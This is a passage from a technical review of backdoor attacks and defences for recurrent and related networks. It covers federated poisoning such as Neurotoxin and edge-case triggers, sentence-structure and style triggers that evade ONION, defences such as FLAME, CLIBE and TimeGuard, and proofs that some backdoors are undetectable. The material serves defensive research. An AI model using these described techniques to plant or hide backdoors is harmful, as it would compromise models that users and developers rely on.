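4. Average them and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S$, where $S$ is the median from the previous step.

The median adapts the bound to the stage of training, since honest updates shrink as the model converges. If five updates have sizes of 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 9, the bound is 1.1, and the attacker can't raise it by making the largest one larger still. The multiplier is

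$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides the influence of individual training examples. Smaller values mean more noise. The proof that this noise suffices covers linear models, and for neural networks the support is experimental.

On the GRU, after clustering and clipping, noise of 0.01 was enough to remove the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 100%. The next table compares FLAME with other defences on the GRU and on a Reddit LSTM, against attackers who trained their updates to look normal. Krum uses only the update closest to the others. The median defence takes the median of each weight instead of the average, and FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble each other.

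| Defence | LSTM, backdoor accuracy | LSTM, ordinary accuracy | GRU, backdoor accuracy | GRU, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 100% | 9.6% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 82.3% |
| Median | 0% | 22.0% | 0% | 87.7% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 22.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| FLAME | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 99.8% |

An ordinary accuracy of about 22% is normal for next-word prediction, and the LSTM reached 22.7% without any attack. FLAME was the only defence that worked on both networks with almost no loss of accuracy, but two simpler defences did equally well on the LSTM. The median may not always preserve accuracy so well, since it lowered the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' LSTM from 19.3% to 16.2% in tests without attackers.

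FLAME's clustering step is easy to evade. When 80 of 200 clients each poisoned a random 5% to 20% of their data, no clear gap separated their updates from the honest ones. Clustering alone detected none of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%, although most of the malicious updates were still accepted. FLAME fails when more than half of the clients are malicious, because it accepts the majority's updates.

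FLAME also has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. It therefore proposes a version in which each phone splits its update between two servers. Neither server can read the update alone, and together they carry out the calculation in encrypted form. This protects users only if the two servers don't collude.

### Backdoors that honest training leaves alone

A defence that limits each update relies partly on honest clients to undo any malicious changes that get through. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, make that unlikely by using rare inputs, which they call edge cases, as triggers, so that hardly any honest client has text that would correct the model. One of their backdoors makes a sentiment classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Another makes a next-word model complete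 sentences about Athens with unpleasant words.

The attacker gets past clipping by repeatedly pulling the malicious model back to within a distance $\delta$ of the global model during training, so the finished update is already smaller than the clipping bound. Wang and colleagues report that such attacks succeed on several kinds of network, including LSTMs, when 0.5–1% of users are malicious, and that clipping, weak noise and Krum do not stop them. They also warn that a server that rejects unusual updates will reject updates from honest users with unusual data, such as people who write about uncommon subjects.

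FLAME's evaluation included an edge-case attack, but only on images. The defense lowered backdoor accuracy from 42.8% to 4.0% and ordinary accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%. Its ability to protect the LSTM with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy may therefore not extend to rare triggers.

Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change, instead of relying on rare text. Most of the change in each round falls on a small share of the weights, so the attacker finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's update and leaves them alone while training the backdoor. In the experiments, avoiding about the top 1% worked well.

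Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on Reddit data with ten devices per round. The server clipped every update as tightly as it could without slowing training. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy within 11 rounds and disappeared within 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and had some effect for more than 170. If each round had a fixed chance of erasing the backdoor, that chance would be about 6% for the ordinary backdoor and 1% for Neurotoxin.

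The gap was largest for the shortest trigger, a single common word. With that trigger, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds under the ordinary attack and 122 under Neurotoxin. In a larger test with 100 devices per round, the attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates. The Neurotoxin backdoor still lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary one.

Noise shortens the life of these backdoors more than that of ordinary ones, because it also changes the weights that honest clients leave alone. A noise level of 0.001, too low to reduce ordinary accuracy, cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin from 70 rounds to 41 and that of the ordinary attack from 17 to 13. Removing the backdoor faster requires more noise, and the GRU experiment shows how quickly ordinary accuracy then falls if the server uses noise alone.

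### Results from 2025

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists next-word prediction on phones as a target and describes Chameleon, another attack whose backdoor is designed to last after the attackers leave. Testing both Chameleon and Neurotoxin on images, Dao and colleagues found that when the malicious clients train on different data, their updates point in different directions and the backdoor fades sooner.

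Dao and colleagues also attacked a Reddit LSTM, using the sentence "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" and scaled updates. The attackers controlled 10% of the clients and attacked for 200 rounds. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after they stopped, falling by less than one percentage point over the last 50 of those rounds. The server used plain averaging, so this result measures the danger to an undefended LSTM.

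They tested the defences only on images, where FLAME did much worse than in its developers' experiments. On small photographs, it rejected 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. If it had rejected updates at random, about 15% of them would have been malicious, since rounds with attackers had an average of 1.5 among ten clients. FLAME was therefore mostly rejecting honest clients with unusual data, as Wang and colleagues had warned. Each rejection gave the remaining attackers more influence, which may explain why the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% with plain averaging. On handwritten characters, FLAME rejected 69.4% of the malicious updates, but also 39.3% of all updates in rounds without attackers.

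Reddit users also write about very different things, so these results are a reason to repeat FLAME's LSTM experiment before relying on it. Much of the newer work concerns large language models. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes SecFFT, a detector for backdoors planted during federated fine-tuning. The survey also reports that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the embedding of a single word. This attack could threaten LSTMs too, since they also take word embeddings as input.

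### Fine-tuning a trojaned model

If prevention fails, or if the model came from someone else, the defender has to repair the model. The most direct method is to remove the poisoned examples from the training data and retrain, but this requires access to that data. Fine-tuning needs only some clean data, on which the defender continues training the model, hoping to remove the backdoor.

After a federated attack ends, the remaining rounds in effect test whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor, because all the updates come from honest clients. On recurrent networks, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary backdoor was gone after 24 such rounds, while Dao and colleagues' was almost intact after 200.

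The triggers probably account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used common phrases, such as generalisations about groups of people, so training on honest participants' text kept correcting the model's predictions. The other study's trigger mentioned Astoria, which rarely comes up in ordinary text. Clipping also limited the size of the changes that Zhang and colleagues' attacker could make, whereas the attackers in the other study faced no limit. A rare trigger also survived fine-tuning in the LSTM agent that plays the game Surround.

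A defender who fine-tunes a text model should therefore choose texts that cover as much of the vocabulary as possible, including rare words. A higher learning rate may also help. In experiments on images, Dao and colleagues found that a federated model lost its backdoor faster when the server gave new updates more weight. But a rate high enough to erase a deeply stored backdoor may also erase part of what the network learned from a much larger training set.

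### Why pruning is riskier in an LSTM

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, deletes units before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean data through the network, finds the units that hardly respond, and removes them one by one until accuracy starts to fall. The idea is that a backdoor often uses units that ordinary inputs leave idle. Fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost to pruning and may weaken what remains of the backdoor. Dao and colleagues list fine-pruning as an option for a federated server that has clean data, which servers normally lack, but they did not test it.

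Pruning might work on recurrent networks, since changing a few units redirected the GE Research agent without damaging its navigation. But Yang and colleagues did not test pruning, and none of the federated studies pruned an LSTM or a GRU.

In many image networks, an idle filter outputs zero on clean pictures, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output on them. An idle LSTM unit can instead hold the same nonzero value throughout every clean text, and other units may depend on that value. In a layer of 128 units, each unit feeds all four sets of recurrent weights, so deleting one removes 512 connections that the network uses at every step.

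Suppose a unit always has the value 0.6 on clean text and feeds the forget gate of another cell with a weight of 2. It contributes 1.2 to a total input of 3, and the gate is at $\sigma(3)$ = 0.953. After the deletion the input is 1.8 and the gate is at 0.858. The difference looks small, but it applies to every word:

| | Forget gate | Share of the cell's value left after 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.953 | 38% |
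| After pruning | 0.858 | 5% |

The second cell has lost most of its long-term memory, even though the defender deleted a unit that seemed to do nothing. An image filter also acts at many positions in a picture, but its output goes to the next layer and does not feed back into its own layer.

The defender can avoid this problem by fixing the unit at its average clean value instead of deleting it. The other units then receive the same input on clean text as before, but a trigger can no longer send a signal through the fixed unit. This also suggests ranking units by how much they vary on clean text rather than by their average activity, because a cell that stores the trigger should be nearly constant until the trigger appears. The method will still fail if the backdoor shares units with the ordinary task, because those units vary on clean text too.

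### Unlearning a recovered trigger

If a scanner has reconstructed the trigger, the defender can use it to teach the network the correct response. They take clean texts $x$ with correct labels $y$, insert the trigger $t$ into a copy of each, and minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \left[ \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \ell\big(f(x + t), y\big) \right]$$

where $f$ is the network and $\ell$ the classification loss. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second teaches the network that the trigger doesn't change the label, which solves the main problem of fine-tuning, that clean data rarely contain the trigger. In a recurrent network, the defender should insert it at many different positions, so that the network also learns to ignore a trigger stored many words earlier.

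How well retraining removes a backdoor depends on how much of the trigger the scanner found. T-Miner, for example, found only "stuffed" from the trigger "white stuffed meatballs". A network retrained using only that word might still respond to the other two, and the defender would then have to scan and retrain again until the scanner found nothing suspicious.

The closest measurement on recurrent networks is PolicyCleanse's repair of LSTM agents. DUP repairs text models, but its developers tested it only on Transformers. Dao and colleagues describe FLIP, a federated version in which phones search for triggers and train the model to resist them. For a keyboard model, each phone would have to search a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which is much harder than adjusting the pixels of an image.

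A defender with no labelled data could retrain the suspect model using its own outputs as labels, as TMT does for robot policies. The defender could even use artificial texts, like T-Miner's nonsense sentences. But retraining on nonsense does little to preserve the network's accuracy on real sentences, so the defender would still need a few real examples to check that the repaired model works.

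## Attacks that the tests do not cover, and what theory says about detection

A defender must be able to write out a trigger before making the model unlearn it, but some triggers have no fixed wording. If the attacker uses a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, two triggered texts may share no words. BKI, InterRNN and trigger reconstruction all search for particular words, so they are poorly suited to detecting these triggers.

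### Sentence structure and style as triggers

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, attacked a two-layer bidirectional LSTM using a rare sentence structure as the trigger. An LSTM-based paraphrasing program rewrote training sentences so that they opened with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The poisoned sentences made up 20% of the training set.

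The next table gives the attack success rate without any defence and with ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent. The tasks are classifying film-review sentences (SST-2), detecting offensive messages (OLID) and sorting news by topic (AG's News).

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.1% → 47.8% | 98.8% → 86.5% | 93.1% → 92.2% |
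| OLID | 98.2% → 47.2% | 99.8% → 74.6% | 98.4% → 97.8% |
| AG's News | 96.0% → 31.5% | 100% → 66.7% | 98.5% → 98.6% |

ONION has no effect on the structural trigger because no single word is out of place. The rewritten sentences had a lower average perplexity than ordinary ones (187 compared with 224). Human annotators looking for 40 rewritten sentences among 160 ordinary ones had an F1 score of 9.9 out of 100, lower than the score of about 20 expected from picking 40 sentences at random. They scored 86.8 when looking for fixed trigger sentences.

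Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting every SST-2 input before classification, either by translating it into Chinese and back or by paraphrasing it into a very common sentence structure.

| Defence | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 98.8% | 93.1% | 79.0% |
| Translation and back | 49.2% | 54.2% | 87.2% | 69.3% |
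| Common structure | 60.8% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 73.2% |

Much of the structural-trigger backdoor probably still works in the last result, although Qi and colleagues call that result satisfactory. A clean model with 73.2% accuracy would misclassify roughly 27% of negative sentences as positive, while the trojaned model misclassifies 69.1%. Both defences also reduce accuracy so much that Qi and colleagues consider them impractical.

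A defender who has the training set could more simply parse the sentences and count their structures, although Qi and colleagues did not test this. The trigger structure normally occurs in about 0.01% of SST-2's 6,920 training sentences, or roughly one sentence. After the attack it occurs in nearly 1,400, all with the same label, so the count would reveal it immediately. The attacker could choose a more common structure, with some loss of effectiveness. On BERT, the attack still worked 88.9% of the time with a structure that 32% of the training sentences already had. Poisoning 20% of the sentences would raise that share only to about 46%, which is less conspicuous.

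Style triggers work similarly. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, succeeds more than 90% of the time and withstands ONION. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* points out that a very distinctive style may work better as a trigger but is easier to notice. An attacker may therefore prefer a moderately distinctive style.

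*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) presents a defence against structural triggers and tests it on BERT. Substituting words can change a sentence's meaning while keeping its structure. If the label then stays the same, the structure may be controlling it. STRIP-ViTA also replaces words, but at random positions, which would usually break the structure too.

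Newer tests have not varied the trigger much. The 2025 pruning paper and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) both use the same structure as *Hidden Killer*, so a good result in either is weak evidence that the method works on other structures.

### CLIBE: searching the weights instead of the words

PICCOLO and DBS assume that some fixed words will change most of a trojaned model's predictions. Against the structural trigger, they find such words only for certain choices of clean texts. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *CLIBE*, a detector presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, put the chance that randomly chosen texts yield a success rate of 80% at less than 5%. Their own method searches for a change to the model instead of a change to the input:

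1. For each pair of classes, collect texts that the model confidently assigns to the first class. They can come from a general source such as Wikipedia.
2. Use a few of these texts to find a small change to the model's weights that moves them into the second class.
3. Run the remaining texts through the altered model and record the difference between the scores of the two classes.
4. Calculate the entropy of these differences. Flag the model if it is below a threshold.

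The method relies on the units that carry the backdoor, which do little on clean text. A change to the weights can switch them on without a trigger, and they push every text towards the attacker's class. In a clean model, the change found in step 2 fits the few texts used to find it and affects others unevenly. Suppose the defender sorts the differences for 100 texts into five ranges. The entropy is 0 if all the differences fall into one range and 2.3 bits if they spread evenly over the five.

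Zeng and colleagues tested *CLIBE* on structure triggers, style triggers and a third kind, in which a language model continues the attacker's text. Its F1 score was above 0.90 and its AUC above 0.95. Three attacks designed to evade the method failed. Among 49 popular models on Hugging Face, *CLIBE* found one that very probably contained a backdoor.

All of these models were Transformers, and *CLIBE* changes the weights of their attention layers, which a plain LSTM does not have. The defender could change the gate weights instead, but that would affect long texts more than short ones, so the differences might spread out even in a trojaned model. Using reference texts of equal length should reduce this problem. The trigger may also leave a fainter trace in an LSTM. Qi and colleagues trained a classifier on each frozen network's representations to recognise rewritten sentences, and it was 78.4%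 accurate for the LSTM and 96.6% for BERT.

### Forecasting models

A forecasting network outputs numbers rather than a class, so the defender has no target class to search for and no class labels for grouping the training examples. MNTD did well on an LSTM that takes electricity data as input, but that network sorted customers into two classes rather than forecasting.

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting. One of its datasets, PEMS03, contains traffic measurements from many sensors, each a separate channel. The attacker altered 30% of the channels at 3% of the time points, so that a trigger pattern came just before the pattern the attacker wanted the network to predict. The network read 12 time steps and predicted the next 12.

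To measure a defence, Nguyen and colleagues compare the clean forecasting error $C$ with the distance $P$ between the forecast for a triggered input and the attacker's pattern. A good defence keeps $C$ low and raises $P$. With a subscript 0 for the undefended model, their rating is

$$\text{FDER} = \frac{1}{2}\left[ 1 + \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{C_0}{C}\right) \right]$$

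A useless defence scores 0.5, and one that doubles $P$ and raises $C$ by 5% scores 0.73. The table gives averages over three networks for BackTime, an attack that adapts its trigger to each series. It also gives the rating for a fixed random trigger.

| Defence | $C$, BackTime | $P$, BackTime | Rating, BackTime | Rating, fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
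| Fine-tuning | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PDB (needs clean data) | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Spectral signatures fail because they score whole examples, in which 70% of the channels are clean. Methods that flag examples with unusually low training loss also fail, because the network soon fits clean and poisoned windows about equally well. STRIP did no better than chance on this dataset (AUC 0.50 to 0.52), and it took 278 seconds to process 200 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the network alone.

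TimeGuard, their own method, decides separately for each channel which windows to train on. It starts with windows that pass two tests:

- **Reverse prediction:** a second network learns to predict the past from the future. The attacker's patterns link trigger to target in one direction only, so poisoned windows tend to be harder to predict backwards.
- **Distance to neighbours:** poisoned windows resemble each other closely, so TimeGuard prefers windows whose nearest neighbours are relatively far away.

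The method then gradually adds more windows to training, up to half of the data, choosing those with low loss among the ones still far from their neighbours. It needs no trusted clean data and takes about 58% longer than ordinary training. Choosing whole examples instead of windows from single channels lowered the average rating to 0.49, which means no protection.

The results were weaker on the ETTm1 dataset, where TimeGuard scored 0.65 against BackTime, the same as PDB, and the clean error rose by 14%. A high $P$ shows only that the attacker did not get the intended forecast. The forecast may still be wrong because the trigger has replaced some of the real measurements.

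The main tests used SimpleTM, FEDformer and TimesNet, none of which is recurrent. TimeGuard needs only the data and the training loss, so it could be used to train an LSTM without changes. If the LSTM starts each window with an empty state, a trigger stops affecting forecasts once it has left the window. Some systems save computation by carrying the state from one window to the next, and a trigger could then affect forecasts long afterwards. The defender should test the model both ways.

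Nguyen and colleagues also mention a competition on backdoored forecasting models for space operations. Participants had to detect and reconstruct fixed triggers, but they received clean data and clean models of the same architecture, which a real defender may not have.

Agents sometimes use a related kind of forecaster, called a world model, to predict how their surroundings will change. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a backdoored world model and a clean one made nearly the same predictions over seven steps on clean data, so checking forecast quality on such data would miss the backdoor.

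### Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs for long sequences. Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which update their state by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Mamba calculates $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input. $A_t$ works much like an LSTM's forget gate, so Mamba's state can hold a trace of a trigger as an LSTM's state can.

Researchers have built attacks on such models but apparently no dedicated defences. As of October 2026, no published backdoor defence seems to target Mamba, and there seems to be no backdoor research on RWKV, so there are no error rates to report.

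*BadViM* (Wu, 2025) trains a backdoor into Vision Mamba, an image classifier, so that the hidden states of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images from the target class. A monitor that looks for unusual hidden states would therefore probably struggle to detect the attack. The backdoor also survived three simple defences: dropping parts of the image, shuffling them and compressing the image.

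*BadScan* (2024) puts the backdoor in the architecture of another image model, VMamba, instead of in its weights, so retraining probably would not remove it. A defender can protect against it by loading the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture or by reading the code.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes short strings that disrupt the hidden state of a model nobody has tampered with. An LSTM has a comparable weakness in its forget gates. Cleaning the training data or scanning for a planted trigger does not help, because nothing was planted and anyone who discovers such a string can use it. A run-time monitor might raise an alarm for either this attack or a trojan, and the operator would then have to find out which one had occurred.

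### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The experiments do not show whether a better detector could catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that for some models it could not, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

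They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Their results depend on what the observer can see.

| Model | What the observer has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries, but no view of the inside | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
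| One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights, training data and random numbers used | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | The same | Sparse PCA, a search for a hidden pattern in random data, is hard |

The first result uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if so, overrides the classifier. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the signing key, so an observer can't find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to the weights. Trigger reconstruction would therefore fail, although someone who inspected the network might notice the extra component.

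In the other two results, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on clean data and manipulates only the random numbers that set the hidden layer. Training then adjusts only the output layer. The training set contains no evidence of the backdoor, and distinguishing the manipulated numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that fine-tuning has limits. For every network, there is another of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent cannot change. An attacker could deliver this second network instead.

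Some protection is possible without detection. The bank could require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The bank could also average the model's predictions over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. Averaging works if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration and the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger alteration. A safe amount of noise is harder to choose for text, where changing even one word may alter the meaning.

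### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' observer has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. A run-time detector has more to go on, because it also receives the input in question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a known class of functions.
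2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random for any defence to work, because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same.

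With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best probability of winning is

$$\max\left( \tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon) \right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $d$ inputs. To do so, they sample inputs, label them with the suspect function, and learn a new function from these examples. A small sample will rarely include an input on which the backdoor acts, so the new function should predict the clean answer at the trigger. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

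The proof sketch gives a winning probability of about $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ when there are enough votes. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this probability is about 98.5%.

If a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a program can also efficiently defend it. The reverse does not always hold, and defence can be much faster than learning, as it is for decision trees. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 branches deep receives at most about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, less than 0.1% of ordinary inputs can reach leaves that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs such a leaf, so the defender only has to check how deep each input goes.

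No efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a very broad class of programs, if one-way functions exist and attackers can use indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent versions the result came from. The attacker can then hide the exception for $x^*$ even from a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger.

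### Why a trained LSTM remains an open case

Neither paper determines whether a defender can find a backdoor in an LSTM when the poisoned dataset is available. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction applies to any classifier, including an LSTM, but the attacker must supply the finished model. Someone who can only add examples to a dataset can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. The constructions that are undetectable even to an observer with full access apply to networks whose hidden layer stays random, but training changes every gate in an LSTM. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors could survive such training. They also think data poisoning is probably detectable, given the success of spectral signatures.

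Christiano and colleagues' positive result would have little practical use for an LSTM. As a rough guess, suppose the VC dimension equals the 2.8 million weights of Gao and colleagues' film-review network. The same 98.5% guarantee would then hold only if the backdoor affected at most one ordinary input in 2.8 billion, and each vote would require learning from about 560 million texts. The real dimension may well be higher, because an LSTM reuses its weights at every word. Their negative result shows that some circuits can hide a backdoor, but it doesn't show that training on poisoned data ever produces such a circuit.

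Their game also differs from data poisoning, where the attacker chooses the trigger. That choice helps the attacker, but they have to put many copies of the trigger in the training set to teach it to the network, and a defender who inspects the set may find them. The defender in the game has no training set to inspect.
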